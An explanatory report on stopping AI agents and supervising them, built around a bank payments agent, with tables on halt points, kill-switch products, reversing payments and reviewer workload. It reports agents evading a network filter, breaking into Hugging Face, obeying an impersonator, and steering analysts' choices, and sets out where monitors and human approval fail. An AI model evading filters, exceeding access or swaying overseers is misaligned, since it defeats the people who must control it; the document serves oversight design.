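A manual fallback is therefore a safe state only if trained people are available to run it. Nurses who have used the software for years may be slow without it, and new ones may never have learned the manual method. They need regular practice, and they need access to patients' records while the software is off. Paper forms are also useful if someone enters them into the system afterwards.

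Employing extra staff all year for a rare halt is expensive, so a hospital might reasonably plan to call in off-duty nurses or send ambulances to a neighbouring hospital instead. Sending ambulances elsewhere works if the fault is local. But if both hospitals use the same triage software and its provider withdraws it, they will lose it at the same time, and each will be counting on the other for help.

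## Stopping an AI agent that acts through other systems

The bank's payments agent runs on computers that belong to several companies, so nobody can stop it by switching off a single machine, as a nurse can with a faulty infusion pump. One part of the agent can keep working after another has stopped.

If the customer asks the agent to pay her rent, the model, which is the trained part of the agent, generates a text request to transfer €850. The model cannot move money itself, so a conventional program reads the text and passes the request to the bank's payment system, which is one of the agent's tools. The program logs in with a digital key and an account that the bank has set up for the agent. Engineers call such keys and passwords credentials. The program returns the result to the model, which produces the next request, and this repeats until the task is finished. The program often runs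 on one company's servers, while the model runs on specialised processors in another's.

A model's output becomes an action only when the program carries it out. Perez therefore concludes that ordinary measures, such as revoking a key or closing an account, will stop the agent whatever the model writes, even if it writes "I will not shut down". This holds only as long as the agent cannot change the controls itself.

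### Six places to make a halt

Perez identifies six places where someone can halt a running agent.

| Place | What ceases | What continues | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | New output | Instructions the model has already issued | The model's provider |
| The interfaces to tools and services | The agent's use of the tool | The program, which may retry or find another tool | The operator |
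| The program's server | The program on that server | The model, for everyone else; the program too, if someone starts it elsewhere | The operator or its cloud company |
| The model's servers | Answers to the program's requests | The program, including tool requests it has already sent | The model's provider |
| The processors | Computing that depends on them | Effects the agent has already had elsewhere | The chip maker or a regulator, if the chips have such a control |
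| The power supply | The equipment that loses power | Effects elsewhere; the cut may also damage the logs | The electricity company or data centre |

The bank can act on its own at the interfaces, and at the program's server if it runs the program. Only the provider can stop the model, which could also stop the agent at every other bank that uses it. Neither company can halt the whole agent alone. Even acting at all six places would not stop transfers that the agent has already put in the bank's payment queue.

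The last two places are of little use to a bank. Cutting the power would stop many other systems as well as the agent. Export controls affect who can buy advanced processors but not what the processors do afterwards. Researchers have proposed chips that work only while they hold a licence that the manufacturer or a regulator renews at intervals. TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* reported that Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, called for kill switches in the hardware in 2025. A chip licence might eventually restrain a dangerous model, but it would be a clumsy way to stop a wrong transfer, because it would halt everything else on the same processors.

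Perez does not present the six as a complete list. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 communicated through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not change. Closing a channel like that could break up a group of agents even while each kept running.

### The order of a halt

None of the laws and codes that Perez surveyed specifies the order in which to stop the parts of an agent. For the bank's agent, a workable order is:

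1. Block new actions. The interface to the payment system refuses further requests from the agent, and the payment queue holds whatever the agent has put there.
2. Revoke credentials. The bank withdraws every key and password the agent can use, including any for email, customer records and outside services.
3. Halt sub-agents and scheduled jobs. Sub-agents are further agents that the first one has started to do part of its work, and they may have credentials of their own. A scheduled job can start the agent again at midnight.
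4. Establish which actions are pending and which are complete. Staff check this with the systems that received the requests, because the agent's own account may be wrong.
5. Reverse what can be reversed, using staff accounts and not the agent's.
6. Preserve the record. Staff save the agent's instructions, messages and tool requests, and note who halted what and when.

The bank should block the agent before revoking its credentials. A block lets the current step finish, whereas revoking the credentials first could stop a transfer after the bank has debited one account and before it has credited the other. But if the agent has found a way round the block, the bank should revoke the credentials immediately and repair any half-finished transfers afterwards.

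Revocation can also take effect later than it appears to. Some services accept a digital key until it expires, without checking whether the bank has withdrawn it. If the agent's keys last an hour, the agent could keep using one for most of an hour after step 2. The bank can issue keys that last only a few minutes, or have the payment system check whether a key has been withdrawn each time the agent uses it.

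The copying for step 6 has to begin before anyone shuts down a server, because a shutdown can erase the program's memory. Keeping the logs where the agent cannot reach them also helps. Perez recommends that institutions keep offline copies of essential records and test that they can restore them.

The agent should not decide whether a stop command is genuine. In a case Perez describes, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and gave the agent instructions. It shut itself down, deleted its files and handed him its administrative privileges. The halt control should therefore use the bank's login system to verify the identity of the person giving the order.

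Other companies may have to carry out several of these steps. Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act requires a provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs to comply with the Act. Perez points out that the article does not cover what the provider and its suppliers owe each other when the system must stop. The bank's contracts should name who carries out each step and give a telephone number that is staffed at night.

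### A payment caught halfway

Suppose the halt comes while the agent is paying a customer's rent. The bank has sent €850 from the customer's account to the landlord's bank, but the agent has not yet marked the rent as paid. When the agent restarts, its records still list the rent as unpaid. If it starts the payment again, the landlord receives €1,700 instead of €850.

A checkpoint, which is a saved record of how far a task has got, reduces this risk by letting the agent resume from the last completed step instead of from the beginning. But if the halt comes after the payment has gone out and before the program has saved the checkpoint, the agent can restart with an out-of-date record.

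The bank therefore also needs to make the payment request safe to repeat, a property that engineers call idempotence. Before the program first sends the request, it has to give the November rent a unique reference and save it. If the payment system receives the same reference again, it returns the result of the first payment and moves no more money. If the program creates a new reference after the restart, the payment system will treat the second request as a separate payment.

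Neither technique helps if the agent has paid the wrong person. The bank then needs a compensating transaction, a new transaction that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. If the money is still inside the bank, staff can debit the wrong recipient and credit the customer, assuming the bank's terms allow it. If it has reached another bank, they can request its return, but the recipient may refuse or have already spent it. An instant payment in euros normally arrives within ten seconds, so the money can reach the other bank before anyone notices the mistake.

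Compensation may also leave some of the harm in place. If the landlord has charged the customer a €30 late fee, returning her €850 does not cover that fee. A wrong email to the landlord is even harder to undo, because the bank can only send a correction.

| State of the payment at the halt | What the bank does |
|---|---|
| The agent has prepared it but not sent it | Keeps the draft for a clerk to approve or discard |
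| It is in the bank's own queue | Holds it, then releases or cancels it |
| The bank has sent it and has no confirmation | Checks its status by reference, and does not send it again under a new one |
| The other bank has received it | Leaves it alone if it was correct; otherwise requests its return |

Customers probably wanted most of the payments in the queue. Clerks should review those due that day first, because delaying a rent payment until Monday could harm the customer as much as a wrong transfer would.

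A compensating transaction also needs its own unique reference, or two clerks working through the same list could each refund the €850. The agent should not carry out the refunds, because whatever caused the wrong payments may also cause wrong refunds.

### Controls that vendors released in 2026

Companies that buy agents have had little information about how to stop them. Perez cites a review of 30 deployed agents, which found that 25 of the developers disclosed no results of internal safety testing and that they published almost nothing about stop features. In 2026, after several incidents with agents, AI developers and security companies began to announce halt controls as separate products or safeguards.

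OpenAI built Control Room to stop agents in its own research. In September 2026, an agent in training got round a network filter. Staff received an alert within fifteen minutes but took two and a half hours to cut off the experiment, according to Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA*.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* describes a new system in which a researcher registers each job with Control Room and receives an identifier. A job that involves agents also needs an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run. The job sends its identifier with every request to a model. Before answering, the inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. Once a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, the engines refuse all further requests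 from that job to any model, while other jobs continue.

OpenAI put the check in the engines because it has few of them, while researchers write their own experiment code and change it constantly. A bug in that code could disable a halt that depended on it.

Output ends within 35 seconds of the order to stop. The delay exists because the engines rely partly on stored permissions, so that Control Room does not have to handle every request afresh. OpenAI wants to eliminate the delay. If Control Room fails, the engines reject all research requests until it works again. This is a sensible safe state for a laboratory, which can wait for its results. A bank that copied the design would lose its agent whenever its permission service failed, and would need clerks ready to take over.

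Control Room acts at the model's servers, so the experiment's own program can keep running and can complete requests it has already sent to other systems, as Perez's scheme would predict. Control Room does not cover ChatGPT or the service through which businesses use OpenAI's models, so it would not stop a bank's agent. OpenAI has separate controls for those products. Clubic notes that no independent body has published a check of the 35-second figure. According to CIOL, OpenAI has not disclosed how often it has used the system or how many stops were false alarms.

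CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells the AI Kill Switch to organisations that run agents, as part of its Falcon Guardian product. An authorised administrator can terminate an agent, prevent it from restarting on a chosen machine or group of machines, and cut off its access to the company's network. The product logs each action. CrowdStrike promises to terminate an agent "where it runs", but its release says that termination works "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint". The gateway is a central point through which a company routes its AI traffic, and the endpoint is the computer on which the agent runs. At launch, the switch therefore stopped an agent by intercepting its traffic. A buyer would need to check whether the endpoint version has arrived.

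The switch does not recall payments or messages that the agent has already sent. Blocking a restart on one group of machines also does not stop the agent from starting on another, or in a cloud account that the company has forgotten. CrowdStrike (2026) later announced that it would extend the switch to OpenShell, Nvidia's software for running agents, but described some of the integration as still planned.

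Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga raised a more basic objection in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. He compared a kill switch to a brake, since a driver still has to know when to press it. He thinks the hard part is identifying in time which agent to stop, and proving afterwards what it did. A bank that ran 200 agents under one shared account would have this problem, because its payment log could not show which agent had made a transfer. Giving each agent its own account would solve much of the problem.

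Other products restrict the agent's access. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, has an Agent Kill Switch that targets the resources an agent needs, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists several more, including Straiker's, which can suspend one agent or revoke its access to particular tools and data; Trust3 AI's, which can trigger automatically when an agent's security score falls too low; and Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, which gives agents identities that an administrator can block. These access controls leave the agent's program running and cannot block a service that the agent signs in to by another route.

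OpenAI has also added a gentler control for long agent sessions, which it described in July 2026. A monitor watches the whole session for signs that the agent is getting around a restriction. It can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the agent continue if the alarm was false. Because the session is only suspended, a false alarm just delays the work. But a user eager to finish the task may resume the session without looking closely at what the agent was doing.

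### How much an agent does before it stops

The 35 seconds in OpenAI's announcement cover only the last part of the stopping time. Suppose the bank runs 12 agents that each take two actions a second, or 24 a second in total. A monitor takes 60 seconds to detect a problem, a manager takes 120 seconds to decide, and the halt takes 35 seconds.

| Stage | Seconds | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 60 | 1,440 |
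| Decision | 120 | 2,880 |
| Halt | 35 | 840 |
| Total | 215 | 5,160 |

An instant halt would prevent only the last 840 actions. The bank would gain more from speeding up the decision, for example by letting the monitor stop the agents itself when the evidence is clear. OpenAI allows this in its research, depending on how serious the case is. But a false alarm would then interrupt customers without anyone deciding whether the interruption was worthwhile.

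Three minutes for detection and decision may be optimistic. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags worrying activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, its teams are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the bank took the full hour and then 35 seconds to halt its agents, they would make 87,240 actions, less than 1% of them during the halt.

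Some misbehaviour may never set off an alarm. Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times. Axios reports that the monitoring caught eight of the 40 attacks every time and half of them never. The attacks were designed for the test, so the figures do not give a detection rate for ordinary faults, but they are a good reason not to assume that every fault will trigger an alarm.

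A monitor can warn of a violation before it happens, but the warning may be very short. In a study that Perez cites, a monitor detected 94.7% of the violations by agents gradually drifting off course, on average 3.7 steps in advance. For an agent that takes two steps a second, that is less than two seconds, so only an automatic stop could act in time.

The bank can also limit how many transfers its agents make before the halt. They make about 3,000 in a ten-hour day, or five a minute. A cap of ten a minute would delay few customers and would limit the agents to about 36 transfers in 215 seconds.

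Perez suggests delaying when an action becomes final, for instance by holding a transfer before settlement or keeping a deleted file recoverable. If the bank held transfers for five minutes, the first wrong one would still be in the queue when the halt took effect after 215 seconds, and staff could cancel all the wrong transfers. If detecting the problem and deciding to halt the agent took an hour, the hold would have to be longer than that, and customers would notice. Perez would delay only actions whose potential harm justifies it. The bank could hold payments to new recipients but send rent without delay to a landlord the customer has paid before.

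### Limiting what the agent can reach

Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist known for her work on auditing AI systems, objects that focusing on an off switch obscures companies' earlier mistake of giving agents credentials they do not need. The bank's agent has to pay bills from the account of the customer it is serving, but it does not need a key that opens every customer's account or changes a landlord's bank details. If the agent never has such a key, nobody has to detect its misuse and reach a halt control in time.

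OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software risks, counts "excessive agency" among the leading risks of applications built on language models. It recommends giving a system only the permissions its task requires and having a human approve consequential actions.

But an agent can also do harm with permissions it needs. To pay the rent, it must be able to send €850 to a landlord, so it can also send the money to the wrong landlord or send it five times. Perez observes that none of OWASP's remedies halts a system that is already running. Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the damage it can do, and stopping the agent prevents further damage through the permissions it still has.

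Chowdhury's point is still a reason for the bank to remove the agent's unnecessary keys before buying a kill switch, which is the less dependable protection. Removing keys takes little effort and works even if no monitor ever raises an alarm. It also makes a halt quicker, because staff can revoke three credentials faster and more reliably than forty.

### Copies of openly released models

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run the models. A developer can later take down the download page, but it cannot halt the copies that people already have. The shutdown duty in California's SB 1047 allowed for this limit by covering only the versions of a model that the developer still controlled.

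An organisation that runs such a model on its own servers may find its agent easier to stop. The bank would control the model as well as the program and the interfaces, so it would not need to call a provider at night. It also would not lose service because a provider suddenly withdrew the model, which happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026. But the bank would have to build the halt control itself and keep staff who know how to use it.

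Stopping someone else's copy is much harder. A criminal who runs a model on his own computer controls most of the places in Perez's table, and he will not use the halt. The controls that companies buy may also miss an employee's private copy. CrowdStrike (2026) warns that tools which only watch the network "go blind" when an agent runs a local model that never uses the network. CrowdStrike's own kill switch seems to have the same weakness, as long as termination works only at the gateway. The problem is likely to grow. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to soon match its own at finding and exploiting security weaknesses.

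Other companies can still cut off some of the services such an agent depends on. A cloud company can close the account it runs on, and a bank can freeze the account that receives the money. Perez compares this kind of cooperation to the effort to contain Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in November 2008. Antivirus companies, internet service providers and domain name registration organisations worked together voluntarily. One participant recalled that the group could not force members to act because they would have quit.

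A control built into processors could in principle stop a copy of an agent even if nobody knew where it was running, but processors already in use would not have it. Until those are replaced, the organisations whose systems an agent tries to enter are often best placed to stop it. Hugging Face halted the July intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. The bank could likewise block a suspicious login or hold a payment without first identifying the model behind it.

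## Giving a human supervisor the means to intervene

Most of the delay in the last example came before the manager ordered the halt. Whether a supervisor can intervene effectively depends on what she can see, how much time she has, and whether the agent waits for her.

### Approving and watching

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish two roles that people often confuse. If a clerk must approve each transfer an AI agent makes, no money moves while she is at lunch. Baum and Laux call her role constitutive, because the process cannot produce a result without her, and compare it to a gate. If she only watches the transfers and can block one, her role is corrective, like a switch, and the agent keeps paying while she is at lunch.

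The EU expert group's term "human-in-the-loop" does not distinguish between a system that waits for a person's approval and one that proceeds unless a person stops it. A bank that starts releasing proposals left unanswered for an hour has moved from the first kind to the second, perhaps without noticing.

Each arrangement suits different errors:

| Error by the bank's agent | A clerk who approves each transfer | A supervisor who watches |
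|---|---|---|
| It enters €8,500 instead of €850 | Can stop it before any money moves | Usually sees it afterwards, unless the bank holds transfers |
| It empties an account in many small transfers | May pass each one, because each looks normal | Can notice the total |
| It forgets to pay the rent | Has nothing to approve | Can notice, if the screen lists payments due |
| It gives wrong advice in the chat | Never sees it | Can notice by reading the chat or from complaints |
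| It pays the wrong landlord the right amount | Can catch it by checking the customer's request | Will seldom notice |

Approval is therefore better for single acts that the bank cannot undo, and watching is better for patterns and omissions.

The supervisor's timing also matters. Someone who watches live can change the current decision, while someone who reads the logs each evening can only improve later ones, unless the bank holds the day's transfers until she has finished. People can also set limits in advance, such as the bank's cap on transfers per minute. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's emergency braking, which is too fast for a driver to correct, although a person can still adjust the distance at which it triggers.

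One employee can hold both roles, but she may then have to notice her own mistakes. A clerk who has approved 300 transfers in one morning is badly placed to see that the agent has been failing the whole time. Baum and Laux suggest having an independent person review the overall pattern.

They also argue that human oversight under the EU AI Act is always corrective. But Article 14 also requires two people to confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it, so some of the oversight is preventive.

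### Time to take over

To intervene, a supervisor needs time, information, skill and authority. The best measurements of how much time people need come from research on automated driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took 2.7 seconds on average to resume control. Averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds, and drivers were slower when holding a phone or tablet.

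Many of those experiments put drivers in urgent situations. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, instead let 26 drivers in a simulator take over when they felt ready, which took between 2 and 26 seconds. Drivers also don't steer steadily as soon as they take the wheel. In another simulator study, *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson, Lai and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

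UN Regulation No. 157 sets the rules for cars that keep their lane without the driver's attention. When such a car needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand" and must normally wait at least 10 seconds for the driver to respond before it starts to stop by itself. The regulation originally covered speeds up to 60 km/h, and a 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. At that speed, a car covers about 360 metres in 10 seconds and over 1.4 kilometres in the 40 seconds that some drivers need to settle back into driving.

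The regulation requires the system to keep driving after it issues the demand until the driver takes over, and to stop the car if she doesn't. Ten seconds would be dangerously short if the system stopped driving at that point. A severe fault can shorten the wait, so the driver may get less than ten seconds' warning.

The bank can copy the principle. When its agent hands a conversation to a clerk, the agent should hold any unconfirmed transfer and tell the customer that someone is coming, so that nothing gets worse while the clerk reads. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring the time to acknowledgement, the "time to competent control", and what the agent does during the delay. If a clerk clicks "accept" after four seconds but takes three minutes to understand the problem, the bank should count the handover as taking three minutes.

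### Information that does not come from the agent

Some products give supervisors few ways to intervene or monitor usage. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), users of 5 of 30 deployed agents could not easily intervene once a task had begun, and had to wait for it to finish. Twelve of the 30 gave users no way to monitor usage, or only notified them when they reached a limit.

Even a supervisor who is shown all the relevant information may trust the system too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence, or one's own judgement, points elsewhere. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in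 three of the cases. These doctors scored 73% for their diagnoses, against 85% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Because both groups received advice, the experiment measured the effect of bad advice but cannot show whether doctors would have done better with none.

On 27 October 2026, Anthropic researchers published an experiment on a subtler influence. They asked 50 analysts to use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to assess an advice programme at a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts had to make four choices about method, each between two reasonable options, such as measuring yield per hectare or per unit of cost. A coin toss secretly determined which option the agent would argue for, and the agent was not allowed to mislead.

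Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that the analysts picked the agent's option 86% of the time, when about 50% would be expected without any influence. Analysts who had already stated a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them, compared with 6% when it agreed. Afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, but only 15% mentioned their source. The effect on the final recommendation was smaller. When the agent favoured expanding the programme to all farms, 54% of the analysts recommended it, compared with 36% when it did not.

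Both options were sound, so these analysts weren't accepting errors. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* reports that the researchers had deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences. An ordinary agent would probably sway people less. Still, the 60% figure weakens the case for the popular safeguard of having reviewers write down their own view before they see the machine's. It may help, but it did not work well against an agent that could argue back.

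A better safeguard is to give the supervisor original evidence, which the agent has neither selected nor summarised. Baum and Laux ask whether the human could have reached the same judgement independently. For the rent payment, the clerk should see the customer's own message and the bank's record of the landlord's details. If she sees only the agent's statement that "the customer asked to pay her landlord €850", she has little to check it against.

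### Skill and authority

People can also trust a machine too little. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment with an AI tool that read X-rays better than two-thirds of the radiologists taking part. Giving the radiologists its predictions did not improve their performance on average, partly because they often overrode its confident predictions. Overriding everything is no safer than approving everything, so a supervisor needs to know the work well enough to tell which cases deserve a second look.

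General training in AI may not provide this skill. The doctors in Pakistan had all completed 20 hours of it, and the false advice still misled many of them. The skill also fades without practice. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people the hardest part of the job and takes away the practice that would prepare them for it. The bank could have each clerk handle some payments without the agent every week, and show her past cases in which the agent was wrong.

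From 2014, Poland's labour offices used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. Clerks had the authority to change a profile but did so in only about 0.6% of cases. AlgorithmWatch, a German research and advocacy group, reported in 2019 that clerks had too little time, believed the system to be objective and feared trouble with their supervisors. The government later scrapped the system.

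An override button gives a bank clerk only part of the authority she needs to supervise an AI agent that makes transfers. If the bank makes her justify every rejection in writing but lets her approve with one click, or sets a target for transfers per hour, it encourages her to agree with the agent. The bank could require a short reason for a sample of approvals too, and exclude justified halts from her performance figures.

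### What users of coding agents do

Large-scale data on supervision come mostly from programming, where people have used agents longest. Claude Code originally required permission for most actions, such as running a command, but users could choose to approve some or all of them automatically. They could also interrupt it while it worked.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work an agent does between a user's message and the point where the agent stops.

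The two trends are compatible because a user can correct an agent either by refusing permission or by interrupting it. Suppose the agent goes wrong in 10 of 100 turns. A beginner who reviews every action refuses permission in five of those turns and interrupts in the other five. An experienced user who gets no permission requests can only interrupt, and she does so nine times. Her interruption rate is nearly twice the beginner's, though she corrects one fewer error.

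Anthropic interprets the pattern as a change from approving each step to active monitoring. That is plausible, but as the example shows, users who supervise slightly worse could produce the same figures. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks. Many interruptions have little to do with danger. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* lists common reasons, such as Claude lacking technical context or needing correction (32%) and Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

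*SWE-chat* (2026), a study from outside Anthropic, found a similar pattern in Claude Code sessions. Users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code they left to the agent, but they pushed back on the agent's response after about 46% of prompts. Most correction therefore came after the agent had finished. This is usually acceptable in programming, where users can restore an earlier version of the code, but a bank customer cannot always recover an earlier balance.

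Anthropic reports that on the most complex tasks, Claude stops to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupt it. *SWE-chat* found that across all its sessions, Claude asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. Both results may be right, because the samples differ and most tasks aren't complex. Still, a bank should not count on its agent to ask whenever it needs help.

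Human approval performs worse in tests where researchers plant an error. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

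Anthropic tested an automated classifier on the same commands, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers had approved 800 of those and refused only six that the classifier allowed. Requiring human approval as well would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943, a very small gain given that 1,053 people had to review the commands.

Anthropic was using these figures to defend its decision, announced in the same post, to make the classifier the default in place of manual approval on several plans. The testers were also working on a stranger's project in a test environment, so they had nothing of their own to lose. A programmer guarding her company's database might do better, but it would take a test to show that she would do several times better. The decline over a session is what one would expect from people who have approved fifty harmless requests in a row.

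Outside the experiment, users approved 97% of permission requests. This alone does not show that they were careless, because most requests are harmless. But they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work. Plans come up less often and give a person something to disagree with, although she may reject one as a matter of taste. The bank might learn more by asking a clerk to judge how the agent handled a whole complaint than by asking her about each of its thirty steps.

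### Green's objection

If people perform this badly, a law that requires human oversight may do harm. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argued this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) after examining 41 policies on human oversight. He found that the policies assign people tasks that the available evidence suggests they cannot do, such as judging the quality of an algorithm's advice and correcting its mistakes.

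Green also claims that the requirement then legitimises systems that should not be in use. An agency can answer complaints about a faulty algorithm by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on a clerk with little power over the system, while the officials who bought it and the company that sold it escape scrutiny.

He wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show by experiment that the proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to review the case before the agency goes ahead. Without evidence that human oversight works, the agency cannot use it to excuse the algorithm's faults. He does not conclude that governments should remove the human.

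Some replies to Green accept most of his diagnosis. Baum and Laux agree that a person who clicks "approve" without judgement provides no oversight, but they think a prepared supervisor outside the process can. They would also have other people review overall results and compliance. Laux had argued in 2024 for designing institutions around distrust of their own overseers, for example through collective decisions and limited terms of office. These proposals address the complaint that everything depends on one clerk, but they do not yet meet Green's demand for evidence. Baum and Laux offer definitions but no trial, and they concede that nobody has a settled measure of "safe enough".

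European data-protection bodies have moved in the same direction. In September 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published a paper on human oversight of automated decisions. It calls many common assumptions about what overseers can do too optimistic and suggests practical measures for providers and operators. The same year, the Dutch data protection authority consulted on draft guidance on meaningful human intervention, warning that time pressure or an unclear screen can affect the outcome. Both go well beyond the older advice that the human's role must be more than token. But a bank could formally meet every recommendation and still have a clerk who misses most errors.

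Another approach is to have software do the routine checking and leave the exceptions to people. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions, and the agent returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three in a row or twenty in a session. This makes the human's task smaller and more interesting. But the classifier missed 11% of the planted commands, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

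Green's objection is strongest where one person approves a long stream of similar items, which is how many organisations use human review. It is weaker for a narrow task that the organisation has tested. The test he asks for need not cost much. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal, then planting harmless errors and counting how many they catch. The bank would block the planted transfers before they took effect. If its clerks miss most of them, it should stop telling customers that a human checks every payment.

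### Four hundred decisions a day

Simple arithmetic will sometimes show that a reviewer cannot do the job. Suppose the bank's agent makes 400 overdraft decisions a day and one reviewer must check them all in eight hours. Even without breaks, she has 72 seconds for each decision, but a proper check takes five minutes.

| Step | Proper check | In 72 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Read the application | 60 s | 42 s |
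| Compare the stated income with bank statements | 90 s | 0 s |
| Look for mistakes in the data the agent used | 75 s | 0 s |
| Examine the reasons for the agent's score | 45 s | 0 s |
| Record a decision and the reason for it | 30 s | 30 s |

The supervisor drops the three steps that could reveal that the agent was wrong, because her manager can see only the other two. The file will still show a human's name on all 400 decisions.

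If she does the full check instead, she completes 96 in a day and leaves 304 unchecked. Checking all 400 would take 2,000 minutes, or more than four working days, so the bank would need five reviewers to finish in a day.

Anthropic estimated that in some of its own teams, reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could take more than half the working week, according to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026). Employees told the company that checking results had become a serious limit on how much they could use agents.

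One reviewer can check only 96 of the 400 decisions, so the bank has to choose which ones. Suppose 20 of the 400 are wrong and a proper check always finds the error. Suppose too that the bank can identify 80 riskier decisions, perhaps those with irregular incomes or missing documents, and that 12 of the errors are among them.

| Method | Decisions properly checked | Errors found, on average |
|---|---|---|
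| Skim all 400 | None | 2.7, if she does as well as Anthropic's testers |
| Check a random sample | 96 | 4.8 |
| Check the 80 riskier ones and a random 16 of the rest | 96 | 12.4 |
| Hire four more reviewers | 400 | 20 |

Reviewing decisions by risk finds more than twice as many errors as random sampling for the same amount of work, but the bank has to know which decisions are risky. If it sorts them by the agent's own confidence, it will overlook cases where the agent is confidently wrong, which may matter most.

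The 16 daily random checks guard against this. They find an error only every two or three days, but over 20 working days the bank would make 320 checks and find about eight errors. That would put the error rate among the decisions sorted as safe at 2.5%, with a plausible range of roughly 1% to 5%. If the rate is higher than the bank assumed, it needs to improve its sorting rule. A purely random sample would measure the overall error rate better, so a bank that has just installed the agent might start with one and switch to review by risk once it knows where the errors are.

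Neither method adds human review to decisions that nobody opens. Any refusal among the 304 was a fully automated decision, and the bank has to treat it as one under Article 22 of the GDPR.

The bank might avoid this by sorting decisions by outcome. If the agent refuses 90 of the 400 applicants, the reviewer can check every refusal before the letter goes out and still have half an hour left. The 310 approvals would get hardly any attention, and some of those customers would borrow money they cannot repay. The bank could limit that harm by capping the overdrafts the agent may grant without her approval.

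## Deciding who may stop a system, on what evidence, and when it restarts

A reviewer who finds one wrong refusal among the bank's overdraft decisions can correct it. If she finds six before lunch, someone has to decide whether to halt the agent for every customer. Perez breaks that decision into four questions:

1. What can people halt, how quickly, and with what side effects?
2. Who may halt it, and against whose objection?
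3. What evidence is enough?
4. Whose knowledge counts when people propose, check or dispute a halt?

The rules for stopping and restarting a system depend on how dangerous it is to stop. Anyone may press an escalator's stop button, because the hazard is visible and stopping is usually safe. But an oil refinery can explode if someone shuts it down in the wrong order. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California authorized every refinery employee to recommend a shutdown over a safety hazard, but only the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. A cleaner who smells gas can therefore recommend a shutdown without knowing which valve to close first.

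### The escalator at Davis station

Giving everyone the authority to stop a machine does not guarantee that anyone will stop it. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, near Boston. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes. Two of them pulled at him briefly, but nobody pressed the marked stop button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

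The button worked, and using it took no permission or expertise. The Nightly's *Escalator accident* reports that the local transit authority, the MBTA, afterwards stressed that anyone may press it in an emergency. The MBTA also ran a campaign to remind riders of this. Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026) reports that the same escalator caught a woman's clothing on 31 July. This time the rider ahead of her pressed the button, and the woman escaped with a hand injury, according to WHDH (2026). One rescue does not prove that the campaign worked, since riders may have remembered the death.

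Trained people also fail to use stops. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if their approach is unstable, but Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation finding that they do so in only about 3% of cases. A clerk who would have to halt a service for thousands of customers has more reason to hesitate than a rider on an escalator. The bank should therefore name one person on each shift who must decide whether to stop the system, and have that person practise making the decision.

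### Stops used too freely

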